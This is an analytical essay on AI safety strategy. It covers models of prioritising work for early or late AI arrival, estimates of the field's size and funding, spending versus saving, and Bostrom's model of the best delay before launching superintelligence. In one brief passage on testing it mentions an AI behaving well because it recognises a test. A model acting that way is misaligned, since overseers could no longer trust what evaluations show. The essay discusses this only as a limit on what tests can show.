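Uncertainty about future effort raises the value of extra work, because that value depends on the average of 1/r, where r is the total work a problem receives. If a problem is equally likely to receive 100 or 1,000 units of work, an extra unit is worth as much as if the total were certain to be 182, rather than the average of 550.

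This model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt doubted that, so his second model goes to the other extreme. Work attracts more work, the running total grows exponentially, and anyone who raises it by 1% today leaves it 1% higher at every later date. With logarithmic returns, that 1% adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the deadline is in five years or fifty. One unit of work is a larger percentage of a small total, so the past work on each problem, h, replaces n and r:

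v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S).

The median guess was that L had already received three times as much work as S. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives about 0.66, so work on later arrival is about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to be between the two models. The assumption that growth continues exponentially until the deadline favours later arrival, and he thought it was unrealistic.

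All these inputs were guesses. Eight researchers estimated the ratio of probabilities and five estimated each of the other inputs, and they disagreed widely. Estimates of r(L)/r(S) ran from 1.4 to 30. The first model gives 0.12 with all the lowest figures and 153 with all the highest. Cotton-Barratt concluded that neither kind of work seemed better by several orders of magnitude, so an excellent opportunity in one would often beat a typical opportunity in the other. He also thought that work on later arrival should aim mainly to attract more people and, more tentatively, that early arrival deserved more attention than it was getting.

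### The same calculation with newer forecasts

Cotton-Barratt's "later" period now begins in nine years, so the dates need updating. In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord gives AI that transforms the world about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, with a median date of 2038. That leaves about a 30% chance that it arrives between 2031 and 2038. If S now means arrival before 2031 and L means arrival between 2031 and 2038, p(S)/p(L) is about 0.67.

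The other inputs are assumptions. If the deadlines are three and nine years away and cumulative safety work grows by 25% a year, r(L)/r(S) is 1.25 to the sixth power, or 3.8. For n, Ord's 2014 guesses implied that specific research loses about 7% of its value for each year it comes early, or a ratio of 1.6 over six years.

| Assumptions | p(S)/p(L) | n(S)/n(L) | r(L)/r(S) | v(S)/v(L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
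| Median estimates of 2015 | 0.22 | 1.5 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Ord's dates, total work growing 25% a year | 0.67 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Ord's dates, field stays at its present size | 0.67 | 1.6 | 1.75 | 1.9 |
| Kokotajlo's dates, total work growing 25% a year | 0.80 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.7 |

The third row assumes past work equals five years of work at the present level. The last row uses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, which Ord breaks down by US presidential term, with a 28% chance of arrival in the current term and 35% in the next.

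Early arrival still ranks higher in the first model, but for a different reason. In 2015 it was unlikely but very neglected. Now it is nearly as likely as arrival in the following period, and the difference in total effort is smaller. Early arrival still ranks lower in the second model, which gives 0.67 with Ord's dates and 0.80 with Kokotajlo's if past work is equally useful for both periods.

### How large the field is

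*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time workers, 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. The same author counted 400 in 2022, although some of the increase comes from including more organisations. The fitted growth rates are 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for the rest.

The author estimated staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn and published research, and acknowledges that people who work on safety only some of the time could add a lot to the total. One reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the true number might be 50–100% higher. Other guesses are lower. The columnist Parmy Olson wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026) that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would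 mean a few hundred.

Another reader of the growth analysis estimated that the number of people making AI more capable grows by 30–40% a year, based partly on OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000. If technical safety staff grew by 21% a year and capability staff by 35%, after five years there would be 2.6 times as many safety staff and 4.5 times as many capability staff. The number of safety staff per capability worker would fall by 42%.

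In Cotton-Barratt's formula, only the total amount of work matters, so an unsolved theoretical question gets easier to answer as the field grows, even if the field's share of AI work shrinks. The share does matter for work that has to keep up with development. If the number of models companies release grows by 35% each year and the number of testers grows by 21%, each model gets less testing.

Funding has grown much faster than staff. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the field's largest funder committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. Adding up the funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026, though some money is counted twice.

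Capability spending is far larger. Charles Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% in a year, and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. His figures imply about $250 billion for 2024. For every $1,000 these companies invested, Coefficient Giving therefore committed about 67 cents to safety in 2024 and $1.37 in 2026. The comparison is rough, since some of the investment doesn't make AI more capable and AI companies also fund safety research. But on these figures safety's share of the money has risen, even though its share of the people working on AI has probably fallen.

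A sixfold rise in funding does not produce six times as much work. At 21% a year, technical staff would grow by less than 50% over the same two years. Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it funds to spend more on computing power and salaries, which may make each researcher more productive but does not increase their number in proportion to the funding.

Giving the money away also takes experienced people. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruitment post, a Coefficient Giving staff member wrote that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that person the money would usually sit in an account for another year. A commenter doubted this and named five organisations that he thought could already make good use of an extra $10 million. The reply was that some might be waiting for a review that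 nobody had time to do.

AI safety may receive much more money. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates, according to TNW, that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees could together give about $37 billion a year to all causes. If 5% of that went to AI safety, it would equal the total in Manifund's table for 2026. This would increase r(L) much more than r(S), because organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use the money.

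### Where the formula could mislead

Cotton-Barratt warned that the result depends heavily on returns being logarithmic. If the chance of success grew with the square root of effort instead, an extra unit of effort would add an amount proportional to 1/√x, where x is the effort already spent. His median estimates would then give 0.22 × 1.5 × √10, or about 1.0, and the advantage of early work would disappear. With Ord's dates and 25% growth, the result would fall from 4.1 to 2.1.

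The return on each added person may also rise before it falls. A team that inspects AI companies may achieve little until it has engineers, lawyers and enough standing to be let in. If it needs 20 people to do anything useful, the fifth adds nothing unless 15 more join. A problem with 19 people working on it could then be a better choice for the next person than one with four. This is a reason to fund whole teams. It probably matters little for a field of 1,100 people as a whole, but a lot for a sub-problem that only a handful of them study.

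Someone may also do the work later anyway. Suppose a researcher can now develop a safety test that a larger field would otherwise develop in 2031. On Ord's figures, there is about a 1 in 5 chance that AI arrives before then, in which case the test would be ready only because of the early work. Otherwise the early work only saves later researchers some time, which is worth less because there will be more of them. This objection weakens the case for working now on things that only help if AI comes late, but not the case for preparing for early arrival, since nobody can do that afterwards.

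The objection that the shortest scenarios are hopeless is harder to answer. Taken literally, the 1/x formula makes the first hour of work on a problem almost infinitely valuable, even if AI arrives next week. But nobody can finish five consecutive one-year steps in three years, however neglected the problem is. If this makes extra work on early arrival only a quarter as effective as the formula assumes, the result of 4.1 falls to about 1.0. A more pessimistic estimate would favor preparing for later arrival.

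If AI arrives early, some kinds of work are more likely to help than others. Cotton-Barratt suggested that people preparing for early arrival could make assumptions about what the AI will be like and solve some cases, instead of looking for a solution that covers every case. Better protection for a model's weights can also help within a year or two, even if a full theory of alignment can't.

### Dividing effort between early and late arrival

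People can reasonably prepare for different dates. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving soon and an 80% chance of arriving later, and people today have 100 units of effort to divide between the two cases. With logarithmic returns, the best plan divides all present and future effort in proportion to the probability of each case. If nobody else will ever work on the problem, people today should put 20 units toward early arrival and 80 toward later arrival.

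Now suppose future researchers will add 300 units, which can only help if AI comes later. The total is 400, so early arrival should get 80 units. People working today have to supply all 80, which leaves them only 20 for later arrival, even though it is four times as likely.

Recruitment and training shift the best split back toward later arrival. If each unit people spend now on later arrival produces three units by the time it is needed, the best split is 40 for early arrival and 60 for later. The two models differ mainly in the size of this multiplier.

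Ord also argues for a portfolio of work across different dates. He recommends that governments, academics and civil society do more to hedge against early arrival, because people will be least prepared then. But he thinks professionals in AI safety already hedge strongly, and may even be betting on early arrival. If so, they could be neglecting projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book.

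Ord gives the example of a book that needs about five years to have an effect. On his forecast, there is a 1 in 5 chance that it comes too late, so it keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. Long projects can also grow. Giving What We Can, which he and William MacAskill started in 2009 to encourage donations, now has more than 10,000 members. But Ord says that safety and governance are likely to be more neglected now than later, which favours direct work now. If someone's best option would take 5 to 10 years to produce results, he guesses that it would still be their best option about half the time after they consider when AI might arrive.

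Later arrival also calls for different plans. By 2035 the leading companies, the kind of AI and the balance of power between countries may be different, so Ord would rely less on plans that fit today's politics and technology. He also worries that people will dismiss the whole subject if a widely reported date passes without incident. Cotton-Barratt saw the same danger in 2015. But someone who rightly prepares for a 1% chance will look foolish 99 times out of 100, and he thought it more likely that fear of looking silly would discourage people from preparing for early arrival at all.

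These proportions apply to the field's whole portfolio, so individuals don't have to divide their own time the same way. Coefficient Giving, for example, has one team that plans for AI arriving within the next few years, while its other teams hedge across different dates.

### Problems that few people work on

Some parts of the field are much less crowded than others. In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, the largest technical categories are the safety of language models, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and a mixed group of other experimental research. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* lists several gaps for which Coefficient Giving had not received good applications:

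- a credible scorecard that compares AI companies
- better monitoring of the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers
- technology for verifying that countries or companies are keeping an agreement
- more independent auditors with specialised skills

Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found new organisations, makes a similar point about institutions. Aviation has certification authorities and accident investigators, and finance has independent auditors and deposit insurance, but until recently AI had nothing comparable.

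The value of filling each of these gaps depends on when the technology arrives. Monitoring written reasoning works on current models, so it is useful if the technology arrives early, but it may be useless if developers switch to models that don't reason in words. Verification technology probably takes years to develop and has to exist before governments can rely on an agreement, so work on it would need to start well before governments expect to sign one. Auditors could be useful whether the technology arrives early or late, but new firms need time to train staff and win the trust of the companies they inspect.

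Coefficient Giving was recruiting when it described these gaps, so it had a reason to stress them. Some of the gaps may also close quickly. Manifund reports that Project Tailwind offers $200,000 to more than $200 million per project, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5–20 million for starting inspections between leading AI companies. Someone thinking of founding an auditing firm should consider how many others will respond to the same offers, as well as how few auditors there are today.

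## Spending money now or saving it

A donor who finds no auditing firm worth funding this year can invest the money and look again next year. Researchers can't save their time for later, and political opportunities may not last, since a legislature that would pass a safety law now may have a different majority in 2028. Invested money also grows, so donors need a reason to spend it early.

### The case for patience

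The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of an argument by MacAskill gives the example of a dollar that grows by 5% a year to $17,000 in 200 years. The economist Philip Trammell argues that donors should make use of such growth. Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) summarise his view in *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more*, writing that later donors will have more money and know better how to use it. Trammell thinks these gains outweigh the risks, such as financial losses or a change in society's values.

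Suppose a fund earns 5% a year and the cost of doing a given amount of good rises by 2% a year (both figures are invented). After 50 years, each dollar will do about 4.3 times as much good as it would today, so a donor who counts later people equally should wait. A donor who gives benefits 4% less weight for each year they are delayed, which economists call pure time preference, will value that result at only about 0.6 times the good a dollar does today, and should spend now. If there is also a 2% chance each year that the fund is lost, the expected good from waiting falls from 4.3 to about 1.6 times today's level for the donor who counts later people equally.

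Patient donors also have to consider that if they give more to a shared cause today, less patient donors may give less (Trammell 2020, *Discounting for patient philanthropists*). Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, modeled this as a game between funders. In the simplest settings, patient donors spend nothing early on and impatient donors spend nothing later. A patient donor to AI safety could similarly wait while others fund the research, but only if research will still be useful when the others have run out of money.

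### Whether the present is unusually influential

Saving makes less sense if the best opportunities are available now. MacAskill examined this possibility in a 2019 post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, and again in a book chapter. He measures a period's influence by how much good a person can expect to do with a unit of resources spent directly at that time rather than invested.

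MacAskill (2022), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, gives two arguments against the idea that the present is the most influential time. First, so many people may live in the future that it would be a remarkable coincidence if those alive today were among the most influential, and he thinks the evidence is too weak to outweigh this improbability. Second, people's ability to influence events has increased over time, and he expects it to keep increasing. He sees some merit in the opposing argument that the present is critical because everyone still lives on one planet, where a single disaster could kill them all, but he does not think it is strong enough.

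The stronger the evidence, the further it can go towards overcoming the first argument. If there will be 10,000 centuries, the chance that this one is the most influential starts at 1 in 10,000. Evidence that is 1,000 times as likely in the most influential century as in any other raises the chance to about 9%. Evidence that is 100,000 times as likely raises it to about 91%. *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* criticises MacAskill for giving no figures for his starting and final probabilities. Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, criticises both of his arguments and finds his definition of influence ambiguous.

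A donor can decide whether to spend now or save without settling this debate. At 5% a year, money grows to 2.7 times its value in 20 years, so spending now is better if present opportunities are more than 2.7 times as good as those in 2046. They could be that much better even if this is not the most influential time in history. MacAskill more recently estimated a chance of over 1 in 3 that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years, which is a reason to think they are.

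### Dickens's model

Michael Dickens built a simple model to check whether donors should spend faster if they expect AGI sooner. In the model, donors decide once a decade how much of their capital to spend on safety research, without knowing when AGI will arrive or how much research it will take to make it safe. Everyone dies if AGI arrives before donors have funded enough research. Otherwise, donors can spend any remaining money on other good things.

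If the median arrival date is around 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% of capital a year. If the median is ten years away, donors should spend 5% a year in the first decade and 1–2% afterwards. If it is 100 years away, they should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

These rates are low partly because Dickens counts money left over after AGI as valuable. In an earlier draft, he counted only survival as valuable, and donors did best by spending a much larger share each decade, sometimes everything they had. He calls this a toy model because it assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale.

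### Cook and Corlouer's model

In October 2022, Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer published a more detailed model. A single funder controls all the money meant for AI risk and each year divides it between research, influence over AI developers, and savings. With most of their best guesses filled in, the three stocks change as follows:

- Money: dM/dt = rM − x − y
- Research: dR/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03R
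- Influence: dI/dt = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

Here x and y are yearly spending on research and influence, in millions of dollars, and r is the growth rate of money, which starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. Research goes out of date at 3% a year. Influence fades much faster, losing half its value in under three years, although having some makes it easier to gain more. The factor c is how much influence a dollar buys compared with 2015. Cook and Corlouer put it at 0.6 in 2022 and expected it to fall eventually to 0.02, as more groups competed for developers' attention.

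The exponents of 0.3 and 0.2 mean that returns diminish within a year. Spending $400 million on research in one year produces only about 1.5 times as much as spending $100 million. Spreading the $400 million over four years produces about 2.6 times as much as spending it all at once, so a funder who saves everything for the last moment wastes most of the money.

Research and influence together make up preparedness, S, and neither can fully replace the other. If AGI arrives when preparedness is S, the chance that it goes well is

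Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(S − S₀))).

This is an S-shaped curve, nearly flat when people are badly prepared, steep around S₀, and flat again once success is almost certain. The best plan maximises the probability-weighted average of Q over all possible arrival dates. Cook and Corlouer also discount later dates by 2% a year, mainly to allow for other catastrophes.

They called the problem easy, medium or hard if the chance of success would have been 25%, 10% or 4% had AGI arrived that year. The table gives the best average rate of spending up to 2030, as a share of capital per year. (Their text gives slightly different figures for the hard cases in another place.)

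| Median arrival of AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

They concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%, when the actual rate was at most 3%. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best plan raised the expected chance of success by 39% in relative terms for a problem of medium difficulty with a 2030 median, but by less than 2% for a hard problem with a 2050 median.

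They also tried adding a warning shortly before AGI. If the warning let funders spend 10% of their money over six months, the expected chance of success was 36% higher than with no warning. If it let funders spend 20% over a year, the chance was 56% higher. Unexpectedly, the prospect of a warning also made it better to spend more before the warning came.

### Why hard problems can favour saving

The last column of the table runs from the highest rate to the lowest because of the S-shaped curve. Suppose a donor can buy 20 units of preparedness now, or invest the money for 20 years and buy 80. If AGI arrives in the meantime, the savings achieve nothing. With k = 0.1, the two choices compare like this:

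| Starting point | Chance of success without the donor | With 20 units | With 80 units | Saving is better if the chance of late arrival exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 units below S₀ (hard) | 0.2% | 1.8% | 88% | 2% |
| At S₀ (easier) | 50% | 88% | almost 100% | 76% |

On the hard problem, the first 20 units achieve very little because so much else is missing, so the donor does better by saving until they have enough to reach the steep part of the curve. On the easier problem, 20 units already achieve most of the possible improvement. When AGI is probably only a few years away, savings have little time to grow, and a funder facing a hard problem has to spend quickly to have much chance of success.

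This reasoning conflicts with Cotton-Barratt's assumption of logarithmic returns, under which the first units of work are worth the most. The S-curve seems right for a project that is useless until it is nearly complete, such as a full theory of alignment. Logarithmic returns fit better when nobody knows how hard the problem is, or when many small improvements each reduce the danger. A donor who is unsure which applies has a weaker reason to save than in the hard case.

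### Objections to the numbers

Trammell thought the model was largely on the right track if one funder controlled the whole budget. With several funders who respond to one another, the problem becomes a game, and his work on such games had led him to different conclusions. Cook replied that people funding work on AI risk have similar enough goals to count as one funder.

Trammell also found mistakes that he thought made the numerical results unreliable. One concerned the warning period, when Cook and Corlouer expected research money to be less productive and so lowered the exponent from 0.3 to 0.05. If the funder spends $100 million, this change makes the money about a third as productive when spending is measured in millions, but almost twice as productive when it is measured in billions. Cook answered that the error didn't affect the main results, because they included no spending after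 a warning. It does affect the gains of 36% and 56%, so their exact size means little.

Another commenter felt that funders would have to lower their standards disastrously to spend so much. The number of good projects might be limited, and a reputation for wasting money could do harm. Cook and Corlouer had assumed an unlimited supply of projects, each somewhat less useful than the last.

They listed several weaknesses. The biggest was that they left out safety research by people the funder doesn't pay, which matters most if AGI is far away. They also assumed that spending could not delay AGI, and the model needed about 40 inputs, many of them guesses. When Cook varied nearly all the inputs at random, the best constant rate was only 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These rates are probably a better guide than the 35%, and they were still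 higher than the rates at which funders were spending.

Cook and Corlouer estimated the effective altruism movement's capital at about $32 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt the next month, contradicting the assumption that savings grow smoothly.

### What has changed by late 2026

AGI now seems closer than in most of their cases, which put the median date 8, 18 and 28 years away when they wrote. Ord's median of 2038 is 12 years away, between the first two. Kokotajlo's forecast implies a median of about 2031, roughly 5 years away and closer than in any of the three cases. If nothing else had changed, the best spending rate in the model would now be well above 5%.

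Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. That promise was worth about $38 billion when investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. The company went public in November at a price that made the promise worth $112 billion, AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reported. Anyone who had sold shares in February to make grants would have had about a third as much to give as someone who waited until November.

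Such growth may not continue, and the shares lost almost a tenth of their value between the first day's close and the following Monday. They will probably be worth most if AI advances very fast, when safety work is most urgent but there is least time to fund it. Donors whose wealth depends on an AI company may also be reluctant to fund work that could slow it down.

Much of this money has to wait whatever the donors prefer. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three sources with different timetables:

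- Anthropic has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion, into a Public Benefit Fund, but has not announced when the fund will pay anything out.
- Employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, which the company will match with more. Many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will then use donor-advised funds, accounts for charitable money that have no yearly payout requirement.
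- The founders may have to wait up to a year to sell all their shares. Their pledges are not legally binding, and they haven't decided on dates, amounts or recipients.

Money could sit in these accounts for years without anyone deciding that it's better to wait. Most of it may go to causes other than AI safety. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted by AsiaOne, expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier donors. But he says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

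### Whether money will be useful after advanced AI

Ord's 20% chance of transformative AI within five years works out to about 4.4% a year. If money becomes useless when such AI arrives, savings have to earn about 4.6% a year to make up for the chance of being too late. If money keeps half its usefulness, they need to earn only about 2.2%.

Money would be useless after extinction. If AI goes well, the world may be so rich that another donation makes little difference. But if people still own property and AI multiplies the return on it, money saved now could pay for a great deal, including help for people who own nothing. Dickens was unsure whether capital would give donors a useful head start or AI would change the economy too much for it to matter. A donor who wants only to prevent an AI catastrophe has no use for money left over afterwards, so they should spend faster than a donor who also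 supports other causes.

### What large funders are doing

Coefficient Giving has chosen to spend faster. In August 2026 it committed $352 million to AI safety and related work, slightly more than in all of 2025. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute where mathematicians will work on AI safety. It still expects to turn down many good proposals.

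Its spending of more than $1 billion for the year is over a quarter of the $4 billion that Cook and Corlouer thought was available for AI risk in 2022. Donors' wealth has changed so much since then that this fraction is a poor guide to the present rate. If $30 billion were now available, $1 billion would again be only about 3%.

The OpenAI Foundation made no AI safety grants in 2025 but may give about $250 million in 2026, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to give $20–40 million, about the same as before.

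Coefficient Giving expects AI to arrive sooner than it previously thought, and other donors to bring much more money. Because organisations need time to hire and plan, it says, "resources received today are worth more than resources arriving in two years". Suppose other donors give the field $2 billion this year and $6 billion in two years. If returns to each year's spending are logarithmic, an extra dollar is worth three times as much now as it will be then, so savings would have to triple in two years to match the value of spending now. Someone who can sell assets today therefore has a strong reason to spend early, if good projects and people to assess them are available.

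Donors who can't sell yet could still help by making their pledges binding, with dates and amounts. A research group that knew it would receive $10 million in 2028 could start training staff in 2027, perhaps with a loan or an early grant from another funder. Hiring those staff based on a promise the donor could withdraw would be a serious risk.

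## When to slow the technology itself

Slowing AI development would give researchers more time for safety work that must be done step by step and that more money can't speed up. But a delay also postpones the technology's benefits and leaves people exposed to other dangers for longer. How long the delay should last depends mainly on how quickly the extra time makes AI safer.

### The basic condition

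In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares launching an AI far more capable than people to operating on a patient with severe heart disease. Waiting may make the operation safer, but the patient may die first.

Let P be the chance that a launch ends in catastrophe and m the yearly hazard of waiting. Someone who waits t years survives both the wait and the launch with probability

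e^(−mt) × (1 − P).

If safety research makes P fall at a steady rate r, a little more waiting improves this chance as long as

rP > m(1 − P).

The left side is how fast the launch risk is falling. The right side is the rate at which people who would have survived the launch die before it happens. They should launch once P has fallen to m/(m + r). From a starting risk of p₀, that takes

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m + r)/m] years.

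If the launch risk is 20% and halves every two years (r = 0.35), and the hazard of waiting is 2.5% a year, the best wait is about 3 years. In the first year, the launch risk falls by 5.9 percentage points, while the hazard adds about 2.1 points of risk. In the fourth year, the launch risk falls by only 2.1 points, while the hazard adds 2.3. If the hazard is only 0.1% a year, the best wait is about 12 years.

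| Years of waiting | Launch risk | Chance of surviving both, at 2.5% a year | Chance of surviving both, at 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 86% | 93% |
| 6 | 2.5% | 84% | 97% |
| 12 | 0.3% | 74% | 98.5% |
| 20 | 0.02% | 61% | 98% |

The two hazards reflect different views about whose survival matters. Bostrom gets 2.5% a year from an average remaining lifetime of 40 years, so his figure includes deaths from illness, accidents and old age. Someone who counts only threats to humanity's survival leaves these deaths out, because humanity survives them. The 0.1% a year is an invented figure for threats to humanity's survival and amounts to about 10% a century.

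People who count the deaths of everyone now alive should launch AI when the risk falls to about 7%, while those who care only about humanity's survival should wait until it falls to about 0.3%. Waiting 12 years is worse for living people than launching at once, but launching after 3 years instead of 12 lowers humanity's chance of survival by almost 6 percentage points.

### Why Bostrom favours a short delay

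Bostrom assumes that a successful AI launch would cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would let people live another 1,400 years on average. If the only alternative were never to launch, launching would raise people's life expectancy at any risk of death below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to their lives, the limit would be 33%.

When people can choose the launch date, the best wait is usually a few years or less. The table uses Bostrom's own formula, which replaces the final m in the formula above with the difference between the death rates before and after a successful launch.

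| Launch risk halves every | Best wait if it starts at 20% | Best wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 months | 7 months |
| 6 months | 1.8 years | 2.4 years |
| 2 years | 3.2 years | 5.9 years |
| 5 years | 2.2 years | 8.8 years |
| 10 years | none | 9.6 years |
| 30 years | none | none |

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. If the risk halves every month, people get most of the benefit of waiting within half a year. If it takes ten years to halve, waiting a year lowers a 20% risk by only 1.3 percentage points, which is too little to make up for what people lose by waiting. People should wait longest when the starting risk is high and safety research makes slow but real progress. If the starting risk is almost 100% and research makes no progress, they should never launch.

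Bostrom also tried other assumptions. Giving distant years less weight usually lengthens the wait, because most of the 1,400 years are distant. A 3% discount rate lengthens the wait from 3.2 years to 3.5. The wait is also longer if people who already expect many years value each extra year less, and shorter if life after the launch would be much better than life now.

### A pause once the system exists

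Safety research may progress unevenly, because researchers can study only a system's predecessors until the system itself exists. They can then examine its behaviour under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own work. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for the first weeks or months after that, fairly rapid progress for about another year, and diminishing returns later. He therefore favours an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", in which developers reach the capability quickly and then pause before wide use.

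To see why the pause is short, suppose the launch risk is 20% when the system is ready, 12% after three months and 6% after another year, and then falls by 7% of its value each year. Waiting another year after that would lower the risk by about 0.4 percentage points, but living people would lose about 2.3 points by waiting, so they should launch after 15 months.

In some of Bostrom's scenarios, developers should speed up at first to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner. This is a good plan only if they can still stop when they get there.

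He also prefers basing the launch date on test results to fixing it in advance. In his model, the system's starting risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99%, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. The average risk is 50% before testing. If researchers make no changes between tests, one pass lowers the average to about 20% and a second lowers it to 12%, while a failure on the first test raises it to 80%. A developer without a fixed date can use these results to launch early after repeated passes or keep working after repeated failures.

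The tests in the model are too crude to reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They are useful only if developers let the results change their plans. Developers would also learn much less from a pass if the AI behaved well because it recognised the test.

### Objections to his standard and his rates

Bostrom's calculations are "person-affecting", meaning they count only the interests of people who already exist. In 2003 he argued that even very long delays could be best for humanity's whole future if they lowered the risk of extinction. In a note to an online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he writes that he had planned to analyse that longer-term perspective too but left it out to keep the paper shorter. He also advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

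One critic commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* thought that the paper should have stated this assumption more prominently and that societies obviously shouldn't base decisions on it. Bostrom replied that the assumption is in the title and that societies usually decide on a much narrower basis. He has also said that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct.

Another critic found a problem that arises even if only living people count. The simplest version of the model implies that people should accept a deal that kills 97% of them today and lets the other 3% live for 1,400 years, because the average lifetime would rise from 40 years to 42. Most people would reject the deal, probably because they care about how the years are divided and whether anyone survives to continue what they value.

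The best launch date also depends on how long a person has left to live. Suppose again that a 20% launch risk halves every two years. By Bostrom's formula, someone with 60 years left should want to wait 4.4 years, and someone with 10 years left should want to launch at once. Bostrom accepts that these interests conflict and argues that giving priority to the worst off usually favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick have less time to wait. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom's description leaves out the pause, but many of Bostrom's results do favour reaching the capability quickly.

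The best wait depends heavily on the assumed death rate. Bostrom puts deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.8% of a population of 8 billion. The constant rate of 2.5% a year exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay, because most people alive today will die decades from now. At 0.8%, the basic condition gives a best wait of about 6 years instead of 3.

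The best wait also depends on the size of the benefit. If a successful launch added 20 years to people's lives instead of more than a thousand, the best wait would rise from 3.2 years to 6.3. New treatments for ageing could also arrive without superintelligence. In Bostrom's example, such treatments cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, and a 50-year delay would then carry about the same risk of death as a delay of less than 10 years does now.

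Nobody has measured r, the rate at which safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, so its value is largely a guess. Two people with the same values will disagree about a delay if one thinks the risk halves every six months and the other thinks halving it takes ten years.

### A year now or a year near the danger

Paul Christiano also thinks that time near the danger is worth more than time now. In a 2023 comment on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a post from the AI company Conjecture, he argued that as the danger approaches, people invest more in safety and researchers have more relevant systems to study. He thought that most of the safety work done by then was worth less than a tenth as much as work done closer to a catastrophe.

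He also thought that faster progress now would partly slow progress later. If developers made AI a year more advanced today, dangerous AI might arrive only half a year sooner, because it also depends on better chips, more investment and trained staff, which all take time. Safety researchers would lose a year now and get back half a year later, so they would break even if later years were twice as useful to them.

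Pausing AI development too early could do more harm than good. If developers stopped for a year now while chips kept improving, they might make up half of the delay afterwards. Safety researchers would gain a year now but lose half a year later, when the danger is closer. If research time were five times as valuable then, the loss would outweigh the gain.

Christiano thought that faster AI progress had probably been harmful on balance since about the time of GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, but that slower progress later would offset some of the harm. He acknowledged that he might change his mind.

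*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that drawing out a model's hidden abilities always advances AI too. Developers build each one into later models, and nobody knows in advance which combination will be dangerous. The post adds that small gains compound, so a slight acceleration now could bring disaster much closer. A commenter found an error in this last step. If AI improves exponentially, a discovery saves only the time others would have needed to make the same progress, and compounding does not increase that time.

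A stronger reply from people who want an early halt is that a pause may not be possible once the danger is near. By the time everyone can see the danger, the economy may depend on AI, as in Kokotajlo's example, and competitors may be only weeks behind. Developers may also pass the dangerous level without recognising it. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think safety methods have to work on the first critical attempt, want nations to ban advanced AI worldwide.

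Suppose a later year is worth five times as much as a year now, but there is only a 15% chance that anyone will be able and willing to pause then. Planning for the later pause is worth 0.75 of a year now, so an early halt is better if it actually delays dangerous AI by a year. If the chance is 40%, the later pause is worth two years now, and waiting is better. Christiano's critics can therefore accept his view of research and still favour an early halt if they think a later pause is unlikely.

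The choice is harder if an early pause changes the chance of a later one. Bostrom warns that people who see no benefit from an early pause may refuse a later one. But an early pause could also give governments practice in detecting violations. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

### Danger from having a model and from improving it

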